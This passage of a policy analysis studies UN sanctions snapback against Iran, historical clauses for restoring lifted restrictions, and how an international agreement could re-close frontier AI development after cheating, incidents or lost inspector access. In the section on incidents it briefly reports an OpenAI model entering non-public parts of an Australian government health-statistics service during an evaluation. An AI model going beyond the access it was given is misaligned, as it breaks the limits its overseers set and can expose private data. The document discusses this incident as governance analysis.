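|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions lifted? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Draft fails, sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal's term by six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Draft fails |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting goes ahead |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting goes ahead |
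| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed, mandate lapses |

The restrictions on Iran returned without a vote in their favour, but the panel meant to monitor them still needed one. Resolution 2231 changed the default only for sanctions relief, which would end after a state invoked snapback unless the Security Council voted to continue it. Appointing experts and renewing their mandate still followed the ordinary procedure, so an objection from Russia or China could keep the panel empty. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if its members had to choose inspectors after the restrictions returned. It would not depend on such a vote if inspectors were already at work during the staged opening and their mandate continued by default.

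France has said it will look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One precedent is North Korea. After a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions there, a group of governments set up their own team. A similar team for Iran could include the E3 and the United States. It could gather much of the same evidence as a UN panel, though Moscow and Beijing would find its reports easier to dismiss.

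### Who has enforced the sanctions

European governments acted at once. On 29 September 2025 the EU restored the economic sanctions it had lifted under the deal, including its ban on buying Iranian crude oil and its freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. On the same day, Britain announced new sanctions on people and organisations linked to the nuclear programme.

There is little evidence about the rest of the world, partly because the panel that would have collected it does not exist. But by June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, up from nine in March. Exemptions are only useful to those applying the freeze, so at least some governments or banks were doing so. The committee objected to none of the requests. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

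According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the US ambassador told the UN Security Council that Russia had repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Both would violate the restored arms restrictions if those restrictions bind Russia. The allegations come from a state at war with Iran, and there is no UN panel to check them.

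Iranian oil sales to China are a poor test of whether the snapback was enforced, because the old UN resolutions did not ban other countries from buying Iranian crude. American sanctions target that trade, and Washington had restored them seven years before the E3's notice. A fall in Chinese purchases after September 2025 would therefore be better evidence of pressure from the US Treasury than of the snapback's effect, and steady purchases would not show that China was breaking a UN oil ban.

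The fall in Iran's currency is also hard to interpret. The rial reached record lows as the deadline passed in September 2025, three months after one war and amid fears of another, so traders may well have been reacting to the UN vote, the prospect of more bombing, or both. The United States also increased its pressure afterwards. On the day of the panel veto in 2026, the Treasury and State Departments announced measures against digital-currency networks that they accused of moving money for Iran.

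### What Iran did

Iran seems to have stopped enriching uranium, as the restored resolutions demand, but it had stopped before the E3 sent their notice. Davenport wrote in September 2025 that Iran did not appear to be enriching, because its plants at Natanz and Fordow were damaged. Since the bombing had already stopped enrichment for the moment, there is no way to tell whether the sanctions would have stopped it.

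Iran's cooperation with inspectors is a better guide, since Iran could still choose whether to cooperate. The threat of snapback seems to have had some effect. Iran let inspectors return to Bushehr days before the E3's deadline and signed the Cairo arrangement in the 30 days after the notice. Once the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend that arrangement. Araghchi had warned on 28 August that a snapback could reverse progress with the IAEA, so the link between the sanctions and the suspension is unusually clear for this case. It is less clear how much Iran gave up, since the arrangement set no date for visiting any bombed site.

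On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states hosting American forces, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that left the nuclear questions for a later "final deal". They kept exchanging fire while the memorandum was in place. By mid-September the war had reached a stalemate, according to the Associated Press, and China was calling on the parties to restore the ceasefire.

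On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The E3 and the United States had proposed the resolution. It was the first such referral in 20 years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described it as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. When the Council met on the matter on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for immediate access.

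Iran replied that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November covered in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency had still not verified the enriched uranium, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also did not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the 2025 bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr.

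More than a year after the snapback, inspectors had less access than the Cairo arrangement had promised. The E3 were not solely responsible. Iran had already cut off inspectors because of the bombing of June 2025, and by November 2026 it was giving the threat of further attacks as its reason. It had also been under severe American sanctions since 2018, so the UN measures added to already heavy pressure. The effects of the snapback and the bombing are hard to separate because there is no comparable case with only one of them. Iran's suspension of the Cairo arrangement is about the only change in its conduct that one can attribute to the returning UN sanctions with much confidence, and it reduced cooperation with inspectors.

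### The E3's decision

The best argument for the E3's notice is that the snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which any new UN sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. The veto of September 2026 makes it hard to believe they would have consented, since the two governments refused even to let experts monitor measures that most of the Council considered binding. Giving notice was also easier to reverse than letting the power lapse, which would have been permanent. The Council can still lift the sanctions as part of a new agreement, as the American ambassador pointed out before they returned.

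The E3 had also offered Iran a way to avoid the snapback, which was to account for uranium that inspectors are supposed to verify every month and to meet its existing inspection duties. If the E3 had let the deadline pass after Iran refused, Iran and perhaps others would have learned that the threat to use the clause was empty.

The case against the E3 begins with the draft of 26 September, which would have preserved their snapback power until April 2026. The October deadline alone therefore does not explain why they rejected it. Accepting it would have given the IAEA six months to test the Cairo arrangement. The E3 had also made the extension depend partly on talks between Iran and the United States, which Iran could not hold by itself and had some reason to distrust after being bombed during negotiations that June. They also used their strongest sanction when it had little left to stop,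 since Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins. The most urgent need was to find the uranium, and inspectors needed Iran's cooperation to do that.

The snapback did not prevent war, which came five months after the UN sanctions returned. China's ambassador had warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the sanctions were restored, but nothing in the public record shows that the snapback led Israel and the United States to bomb Iran again. They had already done so once while the sanctions were lifted. The snapback also removed one of the few things the Europeans could still offer Iran in exchange for restraint.

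On balance, the decision was defensible because it preserved a legal position that the E3 could not have rebuilt. It failed to get inspectors back into Iran, and there were signs beforehand that it would. The extension Russia and China proposed was a weak alternative because it would have given Iran time without requiring access, and the E3 would have faced the same choice again by March. Slovenia's ambassador said an extension should come with precisely defined conditions. The E3 had privately offered Iran roughly that, but no draft combining more time with scheduled inspections reached a vote.

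## What do other clauses for restoring lifted restrictions show?

In both disputes over the Iran clause, opponents argued that the state sending the notice had no right to send it. Other clauses let a UN official, a trade panel or the European Commission trigger the return of restrictions, which gives a violator's supporters different things to dispute. The table covers six provisions, two of which concern the former Yugoslavia.

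| Provision | Who triggers | Who decides | Default | Speed | What comes back | Use and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, Resolution 943 (1994) | UN Secretary-General | Security Council, but only to stop the return | Restrictions return | Fifth working day after the report | Limits on flights, a ferry, sport and culture | Not used; wider relief followed in 1995 |
| Yugoslavia, Resolution 1022 (1995) | Peace envoy or military commander | Security Council, but only to stop the return | Restrictions return | Fifth day after the report | The suspended sanctions | Not used; sanctions ended in 1996 |
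| Haiti, Resolution 861 (1993) | UN Secretary-General | Security Council, by ordinary vote | Relief continues | No deadline; the vote came 47 days after the suspension | Oil and arms embargo, asset freeze | Used in 1993; a naval blockade followed |
| US–Korea trade agreement, cars | Either government | Panel of three | Relief continues | About six months | Normal tariff on passenger cars | No known use; apparently lapsed in 2022 |
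| EU visa-free travel | Commission or member states | Commission, with a committee of member states | Relief continues, and a suspension lapses after a year | Draft due within one or two months | Visa requirement for some or all nationals | Used; Vanuatu lost its exemption, Georgia's officials are suspended |
| US nuclear cooperation | US government | US government | Nothing returns without a demand | No general deadline | Materials, equipment and what they produced | No known use |

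### An official with the trigger

In September 1994 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 943 (1994)* gave the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) limited sanctions relief for closing its border with Bosnia. Passenger flights to Belgrade and a ferry to Italy could resume, along with sporting and cultural exchanges. Every 30 days the Secretary-General had to report whether international mediators with a mission in the country still certified that the border was closed to everything except humanitarian goods. An adverse report would end the relief on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

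Any permanent member could veto such a decision, so this was a reversed vote 21 years before the Iran deal. The relief was initially limited to 100 days, so a permanent member could also end it by vetoing a renewal.

The Council used the same method on a much larger scale in November 1995, the day after the parties initialled the Dayton peace agreement. Resolution 1022 (1995) suspended the sanctions on Belgrade indefinitely, but sanctions on the Bosnian Serbs would be suspended only after their forces withdrew. If either the High Representative (a civilian envoy) or the commander of the international force reported that Belgrade or the Bosnian Serbs were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations, the suspension would end on the fifth day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

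A stricter rule covered the signing. If Belgrade failed to sign on the appointed date while the other parties were ready to, the sanctions would return five days after the Secretary-General reported this, and the Council gave itself no express power to stop them. The drafters could accept this because checking whether a government has signed a document takes no judgment.

The Council adopted Resolution 1022 unanimously (United Nations, 1995), so Russia voted for an automatic return of sanctions two decades before its ambassador insisted that there could be no automaticity over Iran. On the same day, the Council set the arms embargo on the region to end in stages, but with the opposite default, since the last provisions would lapse unless the Council decided otherwise.

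An official's standing is harder to attack than a rival government's. Russia told the E3 that their own violations disqualified them from complaining, but nobody could have said that to the Secretary-General. However, an official with discretion can be pressured, especially when everyone knows that sanctions will follow within a week. Governments had also kept some control over the commander, because his report had to go through "the appropriate political authorities" and they could have held it there before it reached the Council.

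Part of the relief was irreversible. States could release frozen Yugoslav money and property while the suspension lasted, subject to outstanding claims. A renewed freeze would have applied only to assets still within those states' jurisdiction.

### When an ordinary vote is enough

The UN reimposed sanctions on Haiti without a snapback clause. In July 1993 the commander of Haiti's armed forces signed the Governors Island Agreement with Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president the military had overthrown. The agreement's steps, reproduced in the peace-agreement database PA-X, put the suspension of UN sanctions fourth, after parliament had confirmed a prime minister. Aristide was to return later, so the generals got sanctions relief before they had given up power.

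The UN Security Council suspended the sanctions on 27 August. In *Resolution 861 (1993)*, it merely "confirms its readiness" to end the suspension if the Secretary-General reports that the parties are not complying in good faith. This was a political promise that the Council could keep only by voting again.

The military did not keep the agreement, and the Council held the vote on 13 October, passing Resolution 873 (1993) by 15 votes to none, with Russia and China in favour. Three days later the Council authorised a naval blockade, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. The generals still stayed in power until an American-led force arrived in September 1994.

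The ordinary vote restored the sanctions because no permanent member wanted to protect the generals. A single veto would have left the sanctions suspended. Parties to an AI agreement could not count on a violator being so isolated, since the states most able to break the agreement are also the most likely to hold a veto or have an ally that does.

### Waiting for a panel

The US–Korea trade agreement leaves the decision to arbitrators. Its chapter on disputes, *Institutional Provisions and Dispute Settlement* (Office of the US Trade Representative), has a special annex on cars. A government first takes its complaint to a joint committee. After 30 days it can demand a panel, and within another week the two sides draw three panelists by lot, one from each country and a chair from neither. The panel has 120 days to issue a first report and 21 more to issue a final one, for a total of about 178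 days.

The panel must find a breach, or an equivalent loss of benefits, that materially affected sales or use of the complainant's cars. The complainant may then raise its tariff on all passenger cars from the other country to the normal rate for its trading partners. It must lower the tariff again once the other country has remedied the breach or loss.

The agreement's ordinary procedure would take around 500 days if each step ran to its full length. It would also let a losing government keep its trade benefits by paying, an option the car annex removes. If the two sides could not agree on a sum, the losing government would pay half the value of the benefits at stake.

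Drawing lots also stops a government from paralysing the panel by rejecting its members, which left the expert panel on Iran empty. The procedure is slow, however. Six months of unfair competition is tolerable in the car trade because raising the tariff afterwards has the same effect, but an AI developer that had exceeded its limit could train and copy several models in that time.

### Suspension by degrees

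The EU's power to withdraw visa-free travel has been used more often. Under *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441* (2025), a member state can notify the European Commission of a problem, such as a rise of more than 30 percent in people staying illegally, or a visa-exempt country selling citizenship to people with no real link to it. The Commission can also act on its own analysis. On most grounds, a simple majority of member states can oblige it to suspend the exemption.

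EU Law Analysis (2025) pointed out that the grounds for suspending visa-free travel now go beyond immigration policy. They include a deterioration in relations caused by grave human-rights violations or hostile acts against the EU, a ground that only the Commission may invoke. The EU can therefore respond to such conduct by suspending visa-free travel without the agreement of every member state, which its foreign-policy sanctions normally require.

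A suspension of visa-free travel lapses after 12 months unless the Commission extends it, which it must do if the problem persists. The extension lasts 24 months, and the Commission can add up to 24 more while legislators consider removing the country from the visa-free list. The Commission therefore has to justify the restriction again to keep it in place, whereas the sanctions on Iran restored by snapback stay until the Security Council votes to lift them.

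The EU can also begin by suspending a visa exemption for only part of a country's population. It first used the revised rules on 6 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission suspends visa exemption for Georgian officials and diplomats*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/496* (2026) cited repressive laws and violence against protesters in Georgia, but suspended the exemption only for holders of Georgian diplomatic, service and official passports. The Commission added that it could later extend the suspension to the whole population and that Georgia could eventually lose its visa-free status.

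Satloff complained that the Iran clause offered only one punishment for every violation. The Georgian suspension is an example of a graduated response, and it shows that such a response can be slow. The Commission warned in December 2024 that it might suspend, 15 months before it acted. It then opened what it calls an enhanced dialogue, with a technical meeting set for 11 June, as The Messenger's *European Commission to Hold June 11 Meeting With Georgian Officials* (2026) reported. By 4 December the Commission was preparing to prolong the restrictions, according to Euronews' *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026), so the talks had evidently not satisfied it.

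Vanuatu went through every stage under the older rules. It began selling citizenship in May 2015, the same week its nationals gained visa-free entry to the EU. The EU left the exemption unchanged for almost seven years. In March 2022 it partially suspended its visa agreement with Vanuatu, for ordinary passports issued since sales began to rise sharply (European Union, 2025). It suspended the whole agreement in February 2023. Vanuatu amended its laws but, according to the European Parliament, produced no satisfactory evidence that it was applying them. In December 2024 the Council of the EU announced the permanent end of the exemption (*Vanuatu*, 2024).

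### What silence can prove

Four of the six provisions seem never to have restored any restrictions. They may have deterred violations, but a clause can also go unused because nobody was tempted to break the rules, because the complainant had nothing to restore, or because a government with the power to act chose to ignore a violation.

The car annex is weak evidence about deterrence. The agreement took effect in March 2012, and the annex was to expire after ten years unless a panel had found a violation. There is no sign that a panel ever sat. But the two governments had agreed beforehand to keep the American tariff on Korean cars until January 2016. The United States therefore had no concession on those cars to withdraw for nearly four of the ten years, and its failure to use the annex in that period doesn't show whether the threat deterred violations.

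The Yugoslav border is a better test because international monitors were watching it. In January 1995, the UN Security Council welcomed Belgrade's measures to keep the border closed in Resolution 970. The Council had a new border report and a new draft resolution before it at meetings that April and September. With reports arriving this often, a wholesale reopening would have been hard to hide.

Even so, the threat to cancel flights and football matches was probably not Belgrade's main reason for keeping the border closed. Most of the sanctions were still in force, and the prospect of having them lifted may have mattered more to Belgrade. Governments opening AI development in stages could use the same incentive early on, while they still had permissions to offer, but would lose it as they granted the last of them.

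Cases where a clause was used, by contrast, make the threat of restoring restrictions look less effective than it is, because they exclude governments that gave way when warned. Haiti's generals, Vanuatu and Georgia were all warned before the restrictions came back, and none of them then complied quickly enough to have them lifted. The best evidence that a threat works is a change of conduct just after the threat becomes specific and dated, such as Iran's readmission of inspectors to Bushehr days before the E3's deadline. Such evidence exists only where somebody is monitoring the conduct.

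Restoring a restriction can also be useful even if it doesn't change the target's mind. Once the EU required visas from citizens of Vanuatu, a bought passport no longer gave visa-free entry, whether or not Vanuatu reformed its scheme. European border guards could enforce the rule themselves. The sanctions on Haiti had no such direct effect, because only the generals could give power back. A reclosure would have to remove the danger itself, much as the EU's visa requirement did, but it would depend on developers giving up things they already have.

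### Taking nuclear goods back

Only the American right of return tries to recover what a supplier has handed over. Under the US Code's *International Activities*, most civil nuclear cooperation agreements must let the United States demand its materials and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its agreement on international safeguards. Agreements with nuclear-weapon states are exempt. The right also covers special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that the partner produced with American goods. Otherwise, a partner could return a reactor and keep the plutonium it had made for a bomb.

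Congress limited the right of return to materials and equipment. The statute, as published by the US government's govinfo service, also requires the partner to promise not to use American materials, equipment or "sensitive nuclear technology" for weapons. That term means non-public information about plants that enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make heavy water, and the right of return does not mention it. A government can ship back a centrifuge, but its engineers will still know how it works. Copied model weights would pose much the same problem.

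The United States does not appear ever to have used the right, though the occasion may not have arisen. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since Congress began requiring the right in 1978, but none seems to have had an agreement containing it at the time. Most governments that accept the right have no plans to test, so the fact that they haven't tested is weak evidence that it restrains them.

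According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the same 1978 act provided for halting exports to a country that tests a nuclear device, violates safeguards or continues weapons-related work. The United States can halt exports alone, but to recover a reactor or fuel it had already supplied, it would need either force or the help of a government that had just broken its most serious promise.

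The closest case to an actual recovery involves heavy water that Norway sold to Israel, 20 tons in 1959 and one more in 1970. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and make plutonium. Israel had promised to use it peacefully and to allow inspections, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters*. So Norway's rights were narrower than the American right of return, and the case tests whether a supplier could enforce any claim at all.

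Norway did not try to use its right to inspect the heavy water until the Wisconsin Project publicised that right in 1986. The group campaigned on the issue, so it is not a neutral source, but JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the Iaea the Use It* (1987) confirms Israel's first refusal. The article reported that in April 1987 Foreign Minister Shimon Peres told Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, that Israel would not account for the water to the IAEA. A year later Israel offered to show inspectors about nine tons of unused water, but not the Dimona reactor or its plutonium.

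Even that offer was hard to check. Israel said that it had lost 12 tons and that the rest was mixed with water from other suppliers. Inspectors shown the drums could not have known that the water was Norwegian. The Wisconsin Project's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* argues that a 12-ton loss was not credible, since French engineers who had helped build Dimona described its operators as experts.

In April 1990 Israel agreed to return 10.5 of the 21 tons of heavy water, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*. A 12-ton loss would have left only 9 tons, so either the earlier account was wrong or some of the returned water was not Norway's. The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* reported that Norway bought the water back in 1991 and that the purchase ended its right to inspect. The official explanation was that Israel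 had used up the missing half.

Norway did recover nuclear goods it had supplied, but only by buying them back. It got half of the heavy water, which had already served its purpose for three decades, and in exchange gave up its means of finding out what had happened to the rest. It did not get any plutonium. Its claim would have been even weaker against a country that had never promised it anything, such as India. The Wisconsin Project found that India obtained 27.7 tons of Norwegian heavy water in the 1980s by smuggling it through Germany, Switzerland and Romania. The buyers Norway had dealt with no longer had that water to return.

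American supplies to Israel were easier to control. Israel received about four tons of heavy water in 1963, placed it under international inspection and said it had never used it. Because the water was kept out of a reactor, there was no plutonium to dispute. Israel later also sent the United States nuclear waste from its small Soreq research reactor, an American gift from the 1950s. Melman's *Israel Returned Nuclear Waste to U.S* describes an agreement between the two governments and an American ship that collected waste from Israel and Turkey. The collection was part of a programme to keep such material from terrorists, and Israel had no reason to want the waste.

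## What should trigger a reclosure, and who should decide?

The Iran clause had a single trigger, one state's complaint that another was failing to meet its commitments. An agreement that opened frontier AI development in stages would have to deal with at least four events. A government might break the rules, or a licensed developer might break them without its government's help. A serious incident might happen without anyone breaking a rule. Or inspectors might lose access and be unable to tell whether any of these had happened. Each event would involve different evidence, held by different parties. Most would not justify a full reclosure, in which every newcomer loses permission.

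### Cheating by a government or a company

A government that wanted to exceed the limit would probably do so at an undeclared data centre. Satellite images, electricity use, missing chips or the centre's own staff could expose it, so rival intelligence agencies and insiders would hold most of the evidence. Earlier arms-control violations came to light this way. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recount that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors established a violation only afterwards.

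The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to protect such sources. Its parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. They also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and secrecy contracts cannot be used to silence anyone who reports a violation.

Intelligence agencies often can't show their evidence without revealing how they got it, so a state that accuses another of a violation may be right and still fail to convince others. A short-notice inspection would produce evidence that other states could examine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only once the agreement's Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China would be the council's first members, each could block inspections of its own data centres.

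Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its own Executive Council vote against them within 12 hours. This is much closer to a snapback clause. Even so, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

If the accusation proves true, every developer in the cheating state should lose permission, because its government can no longer be trusted to police them. Developers elsewhere should keep theirs, since they have done nothing wrong and closing them down would leave the cheating state further ahead and give their governments a reason to defend it. They should lose permission too only if inspectors could equally have missed the violation anywhere, because nobody would then know how many other violations there were.

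When a company cheats alone, the evidence is easier to get. The company has training records, its cloud supplier has logs, and inspectors may already have measurements of power use and network traffic. Scher and colleagues also suggest rerunning some of a data centre's declared work to check whether the results match. The company's government has good reason to help, because other states will suspect it was involved if it refuses.

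If a company breaks the rules without its government's involvement, only the company should lose permission. Governments might abuse this distinction by disowning companies they had secretly encouraged, and outsiders could rarely prove the connection. It would be more practical to judge a government by its response. If it doesn't stop the company and admit inspectors within a few days, the other parties could treat the violation as the government's own.

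### Incidents without a culprit

An incident is harder to define than a breach. Finke considers using the absence of AI incidents as a condition for relaxing limits, and notes that courts and insurers already have ways to measure damage. However, it may be unclear whether the harm came from the AI system or from its user, owner or manufacturer. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a public database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If any incident could trigger the clause, it would have been triggered about once a day that year.

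Drafters would therefore need to set a severity threshold and require a link between the incident and the opening. They might count only incidents involving models that newcomers had trained under their new permissions. A threshold based on deaths or financial losses would be the easiest to apply, but it would exclude the near misses that give the earliest warning. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This incident would probably fall below a damage threshold, but it would count under a rule covering models that enter systems without permission.

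Developers hold most of the evidence about such near misses, and they might stop reporting them if a report could lead to the loss of their licence. A clause could reduce this problem by suspending only the model involved when its developer reports promptly, and reserving harsher measures for concealment.

Finke gives two warnings about relying on incidents. The first is that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. Finke was writing about limits that had not yet been relaxed. The temptation might be greater with a reclosure clause, because a staged incident could put rivals out of business and restore the project's monopoly. The project would itself benefit, which is a reason not to let it investigate alone.

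Finke's second warning is that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence that development would be safe without them. In a staged opening, two uneventful years with two national laboratories would tell governments little about a later stage with ten companies and much larger models. A few quiet months after a reclosure would also be weak evidence, because most developers would have stopped work. Governments should therefore reopen the field when they understand the cause of the incident, rather than after a set time without another one.

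If investigators trace the incident to one developer's mistake, only that developer needs to stop. If they cannot explain it, or if it came from a method that many developers share, there is a case for stopping everyone who uses the method until investigators can explain the incident. Closing the whole field is most defensible after such an incident, even though fewer developers will have done anything wrong than in any other triggering event.

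### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not publicly defined "incident". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At that stage, the proposal concerned incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

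President Trump and President Xi agreed to the channel at the White House later that week. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

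Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

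EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should follow an alert. It relayed Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The channel could carry the notice that starts a reclosure, but nothing the two governments have published links an alert to any restriction. That may be an advantage for now, because a government would hesitate to send an alert if every alert put its own developers at risk of closure. It might be better to keep early warnings separate from formal complaints, even if both used the same channel.

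### When inspectors lose access

Lost access is the easiest of the four events to establish, because inspectors know immediately when someone has shut them out. But it proves nothing about what is happening inside, since the cause might be a cover-up, a diplomatic quarrel, an epidemic or a war.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how slowly states can respond. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia formally halted them in August 2022, and the United States first accused it of non-compliance five months later. Russia then suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but without inspections neither could easily confirm the other's compliance. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough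 for governments to tolerate a gap of several months, but a large cluster of chips could finish a training run in that time.

Scher and colleagues propose a response that requires no proof of cheating. If their agreement's technical body decides that it cannot verify how a data centre is using its chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. The restriction would cover only that site and end once verification was possible again. It would apply even if the host was not to blame, for example after a bombing or an earthquake, because the chips would be just as dangerous.

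This works well when equipment fails but inspectors can still enter. If a government has locked them out, they can't check that the chips are off either, and would have to rely on outside signs such as heat and electricity use. If a government excludes inspectors from the whole country, all its developers should therefore lose permission until it lets the inspectors back in. Newcomers in countries where inspectors are still working could continue.

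### Closing first and investigating afterwards

Governments have stopped dangerous activities before establishing who was at fault. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines jet of the same model crashed, killing 157. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and Europe's followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It ordered one on 13 March, after tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested the two crashes might have a common cause.

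At that point nobody had shown what caused the second crash or that Boeing had broken a rule. Airlines that had flown the plane without trouble had to stop flying it too, because the suspected fault was in the design. Investigators later confirmed a design fault, finding that flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. If an AI incident pointed to a flaw in a model that several companies had built on, the same reasoning would support stopping all of them, but not companies using a different model.

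The grounding also shows why a developer's home regulator should not be the only body with the power to close. The FAA, the manufacturer's home regulator, was among the last major authorities to act. Others, such as China, did not need its consent to keep the suspect aircraft out, because each controlled its own airspace. Countries would lack that advantage under an AI agreement, because they could not protect themselves from a dangerous model by banning it within their borders.

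The second precedent began with accidents in American government laboratories in 2014. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a supposedly mild flu sample turned out to contain a deadly bird flu virus, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. None of the accidents had involved such an experiment, but they had weakened confidence in laboratory safety generally, and officials restricted new funding for the work where an accident could do the most damage.

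Agencies could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health later let about half of the projects it had stopped resume. The pause covered only federally funded work. Other governments could continue to fund similar experiments, and the White House could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

Both closures lasted much longer than it took to decide on them. The FAA lifted its order after 20 months, and Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on the 737 MAX again until January 2023. The virus pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments individually. Governments considering an AI agreement would probably expect a "temporary" reclosure to last as long, and would be more willing to accept one if the agreement already specified what developers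 had to demonstrate before resuming.

### How often would an alarm be wrong?

A false alarm matters much more if it closes an entire industry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each licensed developer has a 1 percent chance of committing a serious breach in a given year. Inspectors detect 90 percent of breaches, but they also wrongly flag 2 percent of compliant developers.

Even inspectors this accurate would raise mostly false alarms, mainly because breaches are rare. Out of 10,000 developers observed for one year, 100 would commit a breach, and inspectors would catch 90 of them. Inspectors would also wrongly accuse 198 of the 9,900 developers that complied. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31 percent, would be right. If 5 percent of developers committed a breach each year, about 70 percent of alarms would be right.

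The table shows what happens when a second team, with the same error rates, checks the same developers.

| Rule | Breaches caught | Chance that an alarm is right | False alarms a year among 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 31% | 0.4 |
| Two independent checks, both must agree | 81% | 95% | 0.008 |
| Two independent checks, either is enough | 99% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81% | 45% | 0.2 |

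With one check and 20 developers, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years. If each alarm closed the field to all newcomers, few companies would invest in frontier development and few governments would defend the clause. Requiring a second, independent check would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a century. But inspectors would then miss 19 percent of breaches instead of 10 percent, and the second check would use up part of the response window.

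The last row is probably the most realistic. Two agencies that rely on the same defector or faulty sensor will tend to make the same mistake. Scher and colleagues provide for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which should help. But their technical body would also pass everything it received to both governments, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence if both had relied on the same information.

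These numbers are a reason to act in steps. A first alarm could trigger a suspension of the developer concerned, and each compliant developer would then be wrongly suspended about once in 50 years. A reclosure should require a confirmed alarm that reveals a danger extending beyond that developer. Where the response window is too short for a second check, governments would have to accept more false alarms or set the limits lower to gain time.

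### Who makes the decision

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A, the scenario of a US–Chinese agreement, has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The plan's general rule is that countries ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

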